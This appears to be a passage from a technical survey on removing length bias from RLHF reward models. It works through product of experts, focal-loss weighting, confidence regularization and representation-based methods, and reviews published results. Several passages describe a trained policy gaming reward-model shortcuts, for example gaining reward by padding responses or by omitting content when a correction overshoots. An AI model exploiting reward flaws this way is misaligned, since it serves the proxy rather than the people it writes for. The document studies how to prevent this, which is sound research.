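A gate that depends on the pair is slightly more constrained. Suppose the bias expert's margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, and the gate is 1 on the first two pairs and 0.5 on the last. All three gated margins are then 1, so the main expert would have to lower its own margin by 1 on each pair to cancel them. But lowering the first two margins by 1 each lowers the third by 2. No scalar reward can cancel the gated margins exactly, so the training loss can rule out this gate.

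This constraint still allows the gate to be zero or any other constant. It also allows any gate that turns the bias expert's scores into other scores with the same ranking, such as one that turns a correction proportional to the number of words into one proportional to the logarithm of that number. The constraint requires several comparisons among responses to the same prompt, but Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Shen and colleagues used, provides one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. On that dataset, the gate is restricted only by how the reward model generalizes between prompts.

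A scalar reward cannot fit human preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model, such as when annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A pair gate might then reduce the loss by using the bias expert to fit some of these inconsistencies. That gate would fit the data better, but not because it matched the reliability of the shortcut.

The entropy penalty becomes the entropy of a two-label prediction, H(σ(gβ)). Its derivative with respect to the gate is

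−g · β² · σ(gβ) · σ(−gβ).

The factor β² makes the penalty very uneven across pairs. For two responses of equal length, β is zero and the entropy stays at log 2 whatever the gate's value. At a gate of 1, the derivative for a β of 0.085 is about 84 times smaller than for the example's 0.85. Almost all of the penalty's effect on the gate therefore comes from pairs with large length differences. The penalty is also weaker on datasets where length has less effect. For a β of 0.23, the derivative is about 12 times smaller than in the example, so a penalty weight that worked on one preference dataset may be far too small or too large on another.

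### Debiased focal loss as a fixed gate

DFL weights each pair by the bias expert's probability of the response that annotators did not choose, raised to the power γ. Pairs in which A won have weight σ(−β)^γ, and pairs in which B won have weight σ(β)^γ. These weights multiply the odds in favor of A by (σ(−β)/σ(β))^γ = e^(−γβ), so the population optimum is

m = d − γβ.

This is exactly what PoE gives with a fixed gate of γ, and it explains the earlier probabilities of 0.63 at γ = 1 and 0.42 at γ = 2. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use γ = 2 by default, which subtracts twice the bias margin. The main expert then scores the shorter response higher, even though the evidence without length favors the longer one. For pairs, γ = 1 is therefore a better starting point.

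With γ = 1, the two methods agree even on finite data if the main expert can fit every kind of pair separately. If annotators chose A in n_A of the pairs of one kind and B in n_B, both methods give a margin of log(n_A/n_B) − β. In practice, a reward model uses the same parameters for all pairs and most pairs occur only once, so the result depends on which pairs the loss emphasizes.

At γ = 1, DFL gives pairs whose responses are equally long an average weight of 0.50. The average falls to 0.42 when the bias expert favors one response with a probability of 0.7, and to 0.18 when that probability is 0.9. DFL therefore learns less, on average, from pairs with large length differences. Weighting by the inverse of the bias expert's probability for the recorded choice would give every length difference the same average weight.

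The two losses also differ late in training. Suppose the bias expert assigns the recorded choice a probability of only 0.1, and the main expert already assigns it 0.9. The gradient pushing the margin up is still 0.5 under PoE, but only 0.09 under DFL with γ = 1.

Like DFL's weights, PoE's correction can fade if training runs too long, because an offset of 0.85 hardly matters once the margin has grown to 10. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that additive corrections to the logits, such as PoE's β, are ineffective without regularization or early stopping. Dropout, a form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect of importance weights in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* Reward models are less exposed to this problem than most classifiers because,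 according to Lambert, designers usually train them for a single pass through the data.

### Confidence regularization shrinks the margin

Utama and colleagues write β for the bias expert's probability of the correct label. Here β is a margin, so b is the probability the bias expert gives to the recorded choice. If the teacher has learned the margin d, flattening gives a target margin of (1 − b)d.

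The table gives the main expert's optimal margin under each method, with the probability of A in brackets. It covers the running example, the earlier variant in which A has a probability of only 0.6 given all the evidence, and a pair of equally long responses.

| Method | Running example (d = 1.39, β = 0.85) | Weaker evidence (d = 0.41, β = 0.85) | Equal length (d = 1.39, β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
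| Ordinary training | 1.39 (0.80) | 0.41 (0.60) | 1.39 (0.80) |
| PoE, or DFL with γ = 1 | 0.54 (0.63) | −0.44 (0.39) | 1.39 (0.80) |
| DFL with γ = 2 | −0.31 (0.42) | −1.29 (0.22) | 1.39 (0.80) |
| Confidence regularization | 0.52 (0.63) | 0.19 (0.55) | 0.69 (0.67) |

Confidence regularization shrinks the teacher's margin between the two responses but never reverses it. A preference based only on length is therefore weakened but kept, and the targets cannot correct a pair that the teacher misranks.

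Confidence regularization halves the margin between responses of equal length, even though there is no shortcut to correct. The bias expert gives each response 0.5, so 1 − b is 0.5. In classification this would only make the model less confident in the same answer, but in a reward model it halves the reward for a real difference in quality, which affects the next stage of training. A designer could double all the rewards afterwards to restore these margins, but nobody appears to have tested how well this works with flattened targets.

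### From margins to a policy

A classifier's job ends with its prediction, whereas a reward model's scores serve to train another model, the policy, which writes the responses. When Shen and colleagues trained their policy, they used only the main expert's scalar reward and discarded the bias expert. The exact size of that reward matters because training balances it against a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output distributions, multiplied by a coefficient κ. Lambert derives the best policy for a given reward:

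π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ).

If the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, the best policy's odds in favor of A are e^(m/κ) to 1. At κ = 1, these are the reward model's own odds, 4 to 1 for a margin of 1.39. At κ = 0.05, the coefficient that Shen and colleagues used, the same margin gives odds of about a trillion to 1. PoE's margin of 0.54 gives about 48,000 to 1, and the −0.31 from DFL with γ = 2 gives about 480 to 1 in favor of B. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and Shen and colleagues also normalized and clipped their rewards. But a small error in the correction still matters more here than in classification, because strong optimization turns a slight preference into a near certainty, and the sign of the margin can then decide whether the policy writes A or B.

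Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying the reward by a number has the same effect as dividing κ by that number. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce different policies. Subtracting a feature also changes the size of the rewards. If debiasing makes them smaller and κ stays the same, the policy stays closer to the reference model, and its responses may be shorter for that reason alone. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the reward before and after the correction. A designer could also compare policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

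Normalizing the rewards removes the difference in size, but it also gives the rest of the reward more weight once the length component is gone. Suppose quality and length contribute independently to the reward, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, and normalizing divides by it. Without the length component, the divisor is 1, so each unit of the remaining reward counts 41% more. This strengthens the incentive for quality, but also for any other shortcut still in the reward.

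Some training methods compute a response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of its group, which is all the responses to the same prompt, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) shows that a length term in the reward then affects even responses that receive none of it. For example, if a response is 0.1 above its group's mean and length bonuses for the others raise that mean by 0.2, the response ends up 0.1 below the mean, and training discourages it. The paper instead sets the sign of each response's advantage by quality and lets length change only its size. This resembles confidence regularization and has the same limit. If the quality score already contains a length shortcut, the sign may be wrong.

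The policy can also produce responses outside the range of the training data. Suppose length accounts for a margin of 0.85 per 100 words, but the bias expert estimates it at 0.75. On the example pair, the main expert's margin rises from 0.54 to 0.64 and its probability from 0.63 to 0.65, which an accuracy test would hardly detect. But a policy that writes 1,000 extra words gains a full point of reward from the same error, if the reward stays linear that far. If the bias expert instead overestimated the effect of length, the policy would gain reward by leaving things out.

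Testing the reward model on more pairs from a fixed dataset does not solve this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed data, even by an evaluator who knows the true reward, can distinguish a successful correction from one that removes too much or shifts the policy toward another shortcut. The cases in their proof share the same reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the reference model. The designer has to examine what the policy writes after training, including features that the correction did not target.

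### When length is partly a merit

All these formulas treat β as something to remove. That was mostly reasonable in the classification tasks, because word overlap alone doesn't make one sentence imply another. Length is different because, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges, people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and users sometimes ask for detail explicitly. Lambert also notes that average users often like longer, more complete answers, but that such answers can merely feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. We cannot tell from an annotator's choice which of these reasons applied.

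The conditional independence assumption behind PoE fails for the same reason. It requires that, among pairs in which A is better, the difference in length carries no information about the other evidence. But when a response is better because it covers more points, those points also make it longer. The length expert then accounts for evidence that the main expert should learn.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) contains an extreme case. Its outputs were written at three intended levels of quality, and in all 30 tasks the higher levels were longer on average. The longer output also had the higher intended quality in 99.3% of the comparisons, and human judges preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9%. A length expert fitted to these judgments would have a margin of about 0.70, which is nearly the whole average advantage of the better outputs. Subtracting it would leave the main expert with almost no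 general preference for quality. *JudgmentBench* also reversed the lengths by generating new outputs, but warns that this cannot separate length bias from quality, because changing the length may change the content too.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, require only that length make no difference to reward when correctness is the same. This is a more sensible goal than zero overall correlation between reward and length. By this standard, several recent reward models already penalize long answers too much, so overcorrection is a practical risk. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) likewise found that a very large weight on its debiasing loss minimized the measured bias but sharply reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

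A designer could apply this standard by fitting the bias expert to different pairs, in which annotators compare a concise correct answer with a padded version that adds no information. Suppose they choose the padded version 60% of the time when it is 100 words longer. The spurious part of the length margin is then 0.41 instead of 0.85. Subtracting only this part leaves the main expert with a margin of 0.98 and a probability of 0.73, compared with 0.63 if it subtracts everything. The estimate would be rough, because padding may not resemble the ways in which ordinary responses differ in length, but it would capture something that cannot be measured from the original preference data.

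Subtracting a fixed share of β is enough only if the spurious share is similar for all prompts. It probably isn't, since length is more valuable when the prompt requests a detailed report than when it requests a date. This is the best reason to let the correction depend on the prompt, but training a prompt gate cannot determine the right correction, because every such gate fits the preference data equally well. The designer would have to measure the effect of padding separately for different kinds of prompt and fix the gate at those values before training the main expert.

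## What has been tested on reward models

Two studies of reward-model debiasing tested product of experts (PoE) to reduce length bias, and one tested example weights for reward models that judge answers about images. Neither these studies nor the newer ones that propose alternatives tested learned-mixin, its entropy penalty or confidence regularization on response pairs.

### Product of experts against length bias

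Shen and colleagues ran the original test on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and on rm-static, a dataset drawn from it. Their main expert was a language model with 7 billion parameters, and their bias expert was a 560-million-parameter version of BLOOMZ, an open language model. The bias expert read the same text as the main expert and was not given the length as an input. They added random noise to the vectors representing its input words, which was meant to destroy the meaning and leave the length. They also gave it a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. They describe this rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the two rates they list differ only by a factor of 1.6.

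Shen and colleagues trained the two experts together, then trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using only the main expert's reward. The table gives the average response length before PPO, after PPO with an ordinary reward model, and after PPO with the PoE main expert. The last column gives the rank correlation between length and reward for the ordinary and PoE reward models.

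| Starting model | Helpful and Harmless prompts | rm-static prompts | Length–reward correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 / 513 / 507 | 494 / 517 / 501 | 0.39 / 0.24 |
| LLaMA | 468 / 503 / 485 | 473 / 513 / 489 | 0.26 / 0.24 |
| Alpaca | 513 / 689 / 586 | 532 / 721 / 617 | 0.18 / 0.14 |

The lengths are probably in characters, because the policies could write at most 512 tokens. In all six comparisons, PoE removed 51% to 70% of the growth in length that ordinary PPO caused. Only the Alpaca policy's outputs had grown much longer, so the other reductions are small in absolute terms.

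The correlations poorly predicted how the policies behaved. BLOOMZ had the strongest correlation and the largest drop, yet the length of its responses barely changed. Alpaca had the weakest correlation, but its responses grew the most. This supports the advice to examine what the policy writes instead of relying on a score computed from fixed data.

Human annotators preferred the PoE policy to the ordinary PPO policy, with a win rate of 57.5% when ties count as half. The win rate was 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge and 61.4% with the automatic evaluator AlpacaFarm. Language-model judges tend to favor longer responses, so their preference for the PoE policy's shorter ones is more convincing. The human result is weaker evidence because it comes from a sample that Shen and colleagues describe as limited. With 100 comparisons, for example, the standard error would be about five percentage points.

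The paper also states that PoE raised the reward scores, but its results show little change. For Alpaca on the Helpful and Harmless prompts, four of the five evaluation reward models scored the PoE policy slightly lower than the ordinary policy. On rm-static, three of the five scored it slightly higher. Similar scores are still a reasonable outcome, since the PoE policy's text was shorter.

### Whether the bias expert learned only length

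PoE raised the main expert's accuracy on held-out pairs from 66.94% to 67.11%, and adding the input noise raised it to 67.53%. (The ablation table labels these rows "w/o", apparently by mistake.) Debiasing usually lowers accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, so a gain of under one point is not evidence against the method.

The bias expert's accuracy of 66.6% with noise is more worrying. Always choosing the longer response would be right on only about 58% of rm-static's test pairs, according to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. The bias expert therefore probably learned a good deal about quality too.

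The 66.6% figure may not come from the small bias expert. In a separate comparison of sizes, the bias expert with 560 million parameters reached 56.4%, and the one with 7.1 billion reached 66.7%. Length alone could explain the lower score. But at every size, the main expert listed beside the bias expert scored less than one point higher.

The training loss may explain why the two are so close. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave their bias expert its own loss, but Shen and colleagues describe only a loss on the combined prediction. Their printed formula makes sense only as a sum of rewards, and under that reading the loss determines the sum of the two margins but not how much each expert contributes. In the running example, the margins must add up to 1.39. The main expert could learn 0.54 and the bias expert 0.85, as intended, or each could learn about 0.69. In the second case, the two experts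 would rank responses alike, and the main expert would keep part of the length preference. Only the noise, the smaller size and the higher learning rate push the bias expert toward length.

Another of their experiments suggests that, at least on the rm-static prompts, the main experts still rewarded much of what the bias expert had learned. An Alpaca policy trained on the bias expert's reward alone gave responses about as long as those from ordinary PPO. On rm-static, both PoE main experts scored these responses higher than those of the PoE policy (3.85 against 3.43 for the LLaMA version, and 1.23 against 0.97 for the BLOOMZ version), while a separate reward model based on GPT-J scored them lower (0.15 against 0.29). On the Helpful and Harmless prompts, only one of the two main experts scored them higher.

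Shen and colleagues' whole procedure shortens responses without an obvious loss of quality, but their results don't show how much of this comes from the product of experts correctly subtracting a length bias. A cleaner test would use a frozen, calibrated bias expert that receives only the lengths of the two responses.

### Product of experts as a baseline

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* proposes a method called DIR and compares it with PoE. The reward models were trained on about 80,000 preference pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected from public datasets in *Skywork-Reward*. The comparison used each reward model to train two policies with PPO. One started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already had preference training, and the other from a version of Llama 3 8B that had not.

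In the table, "ordinary" means the publicly released Skywork reward model. Each cell gives the Llama 3.1 result first. The first row gives the average accuracy over nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The second gives the win rate in conversation against the starting model. The third gives the length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4.

| Test | Ordinary | PoE | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
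| Nine-test average | 63.31 / 56.94 | 63.14 / 57.85 | 66.20 / 59.25 |
| MT-Bench | 51.25 / 49.38 | 51.25 / 48.75 | 56.88 / 56.25 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 13.21 / 3.93 | 11.41 / 3.28 | 19.66 / 5.46 |

PoE was no better than the ordinary reward model overall, and it was worse on AlpacaEval, the test that most directly measures quality at a given length. DIR led on every row, but its gains were uneven across the nine tests in the average. With Llama 3.1, three of the nine account for 2.5 of the 2.9 points by which DIR beat the ordinary reward model.

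The training data may explain PoE's poor result. Preferred responses averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, both including the prompt. A bias expert fitted to these data would probably learn that shorter responses win, and PoE would then correct in the wrong direction. Suppose the shorter response wins 60% of the time at a given difference in length. The bias expert's margin for the longer response is then −0.41, and subtracting it adds 0.41 to the main expert's margin for that response.

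Yet an ordinary reward model trained on these data favored longer responses. On RM-Bench, its rewards had a correlation of 0.53 with response length. Some of this preference may come from the language model that the reward model started from, which had already been trained on preferences. A bias expert fitted to the new labels cannot detect such an inherited bias. Before using PoE, a designer should check that the bias expert's margin has the same sign as the bias in an ordinary reward model.

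Another limitation is that the PoE baseline may differ from Shen and colleagues' original method. The DIR paper describes that method as an extra output head that predicts a length score, whereas Shen and colleagues used a separate model with noisy inputs. The baseline added about 10% to the reward model's training time, compared with 33% for DIR.

### Weighting pairs with a text-only reward model

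*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested weighting on reward models that receive an image, a question and two answers. The shortcut was to judge the answers from the text alone. In POVID, one of the paper's datasets, the rejected answers are correct answers with errors added on purpose. The additions often mention details the question did not ask about, so a model can spot the rejected answer without the image.

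This shortcut worked well on held-out data from the same source. Reward models trained and tested without images were right 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 87.1%, 100% and 87.0% with images. The text-only models remained accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, so length explained little of their accuracy.

The method trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one and weights each pair by

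L_text / (L_text + L_main),

where L_text and L_main are the two models' Bradley–Terry losses on that pair. A pair counts more if the text-only model gets it wrong. Debiased focal loss (DFL) has the same aim, but its weight depends only on the bias expert. Here the weight also depends on the main expert's current prediction. The table compares the two weights, calculated from the formulas.

| Text-only model's probability of the chosen answer | Weight if the main expert gives it 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | DFL, γ = 1 |
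|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

In each row, the weight is smallest when the main expert is most wrong. If text alone gives the right answer and the main expert gets it wrong, the pair has a weight of only 0.04. DFL also corrects such mistakes weakly, and this formula corrects them even more weakly.

The dependence on the main expert also makes the margins larger in either direction if an unrestricted model trains until it settles. As the model comes to favor the more common choice for a kind of pair, pairs with that choice gain weight and the others lose it. In the running example, the probability of A settles at 0.90, compared with 0.80 under ordinary training and 0.63 under DFL. When A has a probability of only 0.6 given all the evidence, the result is 0.32, compared with DFL's 0.39. The weights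 can thus reverse a choice based on the shortcut. The larger margins matter little for choosing between two answers, but they matter more if the rewards are used to train a policy. Li and colleagues trained for a single pass, so their models may not have reached these values.

They trained on each dataset in turn and tested on the other two, where the text shortcuts often fail. For a model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on the six shifted tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and average accuracy on data from the training source fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the shifted tests.

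A vision-language model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. Weighting also improved the scores of the chosen answers, for all three training sets on all three benchmarks. With RLHF-V, a small dataset of human corrections, as the training set, the ordinary reward model's choices scored 39.9 on the benchmark MM-Vet, lower than the vision-language model scored without any selection (43.4). The weighted model's choices scored 44.5.

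This is the best evidence that a bias expert can help a reward model, because the shifted tests are separate datasets and the gain is large. The result does not show that weighting is better than PoE, because it was compared only with ordinary training. The text-only model had the same architecture and starting weights as the main one, so it was not deliberately weak. It could learn real evidence as well as shortcuts, because a reader can often recognize a poor answer without seeing the image. The small loss on ordinary data suggests this did limited harm.

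### Focal loss without a bias expert

Liu and colleagues tried ordinary focal loss, which weights pairs by the reward model's own errors instead of a bias expert's. A 27-billion-parameter model trained with this loss scored 93.6 on RewardBench, against 93.8 with the Bradley–Terry loss. Its score was 0.4 points higher than with Bradley–Terry on the difficult conversation pairs and 1.5 points lower on the easier ones. None of the seven alternative losses they compared had a higher average than Bradley–Terry.

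This result is weak evidence about DFL, because focal loss does not target a particular shortcut and RewardBench was not designed to test for one. It does suggest that emphasizing hard pairs in general brings little benefit.

The choice of data had a much larger effect. With the same 27-billion-parameter model and the Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy on the difficult conversation pairs was 71.7% after training on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs and 91.4% after training on the 80,000 selected pairs. About 8,500 of the selected pairs came from OffsetBias, a dataset in which the rejected responses look good but contain specific errors. Liu and colleagues changed the whole mixture, so the gain cannot be attributed to those counterexamples alone. Some training prompts also overlapped with RewardBench, but removing most of the overlap and retraining lowered accuracy on the difficult pairs only to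 89.9%.

### Relatives of learned gates and softened targets

ALBM, a reward model from 2025, is the closest method to a learned gate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes a component of ALBM that analyzes the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. In the DIR comparison, ALBM averaged 63.92 and 57.72 on the nine tests, close to PoE in both cases. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval scores were 10.61 and 5.08, one below PoE's and one above. These results do not suggest a clear advantage from adapting to the prompt, but ALBM is not learned-mixin, so they don't test whether a gate on a bias expert would collapse as it did in question answering.

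ODIN (2024) is closer to PoE. Its reward model has no learned gate, but has two output heads, one for length and one for quality, and uses the Pearson correlation to separate them. If the two heads' scores are added during training, this is PoE with an extra constraint on how the heads divide the reward. This constraint would address the ambiguity in Shen and colleagues' loss.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* ran the experiment closest to a test of softened targets. It replaced the human label on each pair with the reward model's choice, then used the relabeled data to train policies. The new labels were as definite as the old ones, so this did not test softened targets. Such a test would be easy, because a Bradley–Terry model can train on a target of 0.6 as readily as on a target of 1. It should include pairs of equal length, because softening also shrinks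 their margins.

### Fitting the length curve of the reward model

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* proposes FiMi-RM, which also uses a small second model that receives only the length of a response. This model learns to predict the reward model's score, not the human label as a bias expert does. It can therefore detect a length preference that the reward model inherited from elsewhere, which PoE may have missed in the DIR comparison.

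Training has three stages. First, an ordinary reward model is trained and learns the length bias. Next, the small model fits a curve that predicts reward from length. Finally, the two models train alternately, eight steps at a time. The small model updates its curve, and the reward model minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its rewards and the curve's predictions.

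In the fitted curve, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A linear correction fitted to short responses would therefore subtract too much from long ones. PoE can also use a curved length expert, since the difference between any curve's values at two lengths is still a valid margin.

The table compares FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, a fixed penalty per unit of length, and ODIN. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B. The first two columns are accuracies on rm-static. The other columns are length-controlled win rates over the starting policy, first for picking the best of eight responses and then for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on labeled pairs.

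| Reward model | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter | Best of eight | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.72 / 80.86 | 56.88 / 47.63 | 68.25 / 62.91 | 58.56 / 57.35 |
| Length penalty | 79.76 / 79.41 | 59.01 / 51.81 | 69.22 / 62.69 | 57.67 / 57.78 |
| ODIN | 78.61 / 76.81 | 59.50 / 56.69 | 71.38 / 63.46 | 58.91 / 57.96 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.60 / 69.07 | 65.70 / 66.38 | 72.59 / 66.68 | 62.17 / 59.47 |

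FiMi-RM came closest to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair, and its overall accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary model's. It also had the best win rate in all four comparisons. With DPO on Qwen, the average response fell from 254 tokens to 174, compared with 244 for ODIN. The baselines did not include PoE.

The correlation penalty is computed across a batch that can contain many prompts, but in pairwise training only reward differences between responses to the same prompt affect the predicted preferences. If some prompts call for long answers and the reward model scores all answers to them highly, the penalty counts this as length bias. Computing the correlation on within-pair differences in reward and length would avoid this problem.

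### Limiting what the representation contains

DIR acts on the reward model's internal representation. A small classifier takes the difference between the hidden vectors of the two responses and predicts whether the chosen response is the longer one. The reward model learns to make this prediction uninformative. For each pair, the penalty is the classifier's log-probability for the pair's actual length label, minus its average log-probability for the labels of all pairs in the batch. Under certain conditions, this estimates an upper limit on the mutual information between the representation and the label, which also captures nonlinear dependence. Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model.

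This is similar to the adversarial removal that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues criticized for discarding information the task needs. The results show the same trade-off. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench from 47.88% to 64.41% but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.93% to 74.85%. The default weight of 1 reduced the correlation between reward and length only from 0.53 to 0.47. In one comparison, the resulting policy wrote an average of 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

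In another experiment, a few bad labels were enough to create a shortcut. The training data included synthetic pairs that ranked a response with bold text or a list above the same response without it. Bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data and list pairs 1.4%. An ordinary reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%. Removing the synthetic pairs worked equally well on this measure (49.0% and 52.5%) but gave lower accuracy on RewardBench.

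*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* omits PoE from its tests on flattery and formatting on the grounds that PoE is mainly a method for length bias. But the formula isn't limited to length. A bias expert's only input could be whether a response contains a list, or whether it contains the phrase "Yes, you are right".

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden factors generate the text. It proves that a model can recover the factors independent of a measured shortcut if the shortcut affects the remaining factors strongly enough. The reward model then trains only on the recovered factors. If the shortcut is length, the recovered factors would probably exclude thoroughness too.

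They also prove a version that uses differences between annotators to handle shortcuts nobody has measured. It requires that no spurious factor influences all annotators. If every annotator prefers longer answers, for example, the method cannot distinguish length from quality.

### Editing a trained reward model

The most recent of these methods avoids retraining. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the final layer of a reward model, which computes the reward as a weighted sum w · h of the hidden vector h. For each attribute, such as length, confidence or flattery, they first train an encoder so that one of its outputs tracks that attribute. They then calculate C, the covariance between h and this output, and replace the weights w with

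w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C,

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying both sides by C gives w′ · C = (1 − λ)(w · C). Since w · C is the covariance between the reward and the attribute, λ = 1 removes it completely on the data used to calculate C, and λ = 0.5 halves it.

The edit subtracts a bias score from the reward, as PoE does during training, but it subtracts a different amount. PoE removes what the attribute predicts about human choices, while the edit removes the trained model's own dependence on the attribute, whether or not that dependence is justified. Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary validation pairs within a fixed limit. This requires no shifted test set, unlike Clark and colleagues' method for choosing their entropy weight. For a new dataset, the method then uses the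 responses and their rewards, without preference labels, to select which attributes to correct.

The table gives accuracy averaged over five reward models, using the version that combines several edits. RRM is an earlier method that rebalances the training data. The other baseline fine-tunes the reward model on responses rewritten to change one attribute.

| Test set | Original | RRM | Fine-tuning | BiasReducer |
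|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.9 |

The main comparison does not include PoE. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, only raised accuracy to about chance. After the edits, the models no longer mostly chose the wrong response when style and preference conflict, but on average they still couldn't identify the right one. Because the original accuracy was below chance, a model could also improve on this set just by reversing its preference for style. Accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs would help show whether the edits went too far, but the main results don't report it.

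The tests on policies are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained two small models with an original and an edited reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses. For Qwen3 4B, the edit reduced the average length from 331 words to 285 and raised the quality rating from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For Llama 3.2 3B, the length fell from 318 words to 291 and the rating barely changed, at 4.02 and 4.01. Flattery also decreased in both models.
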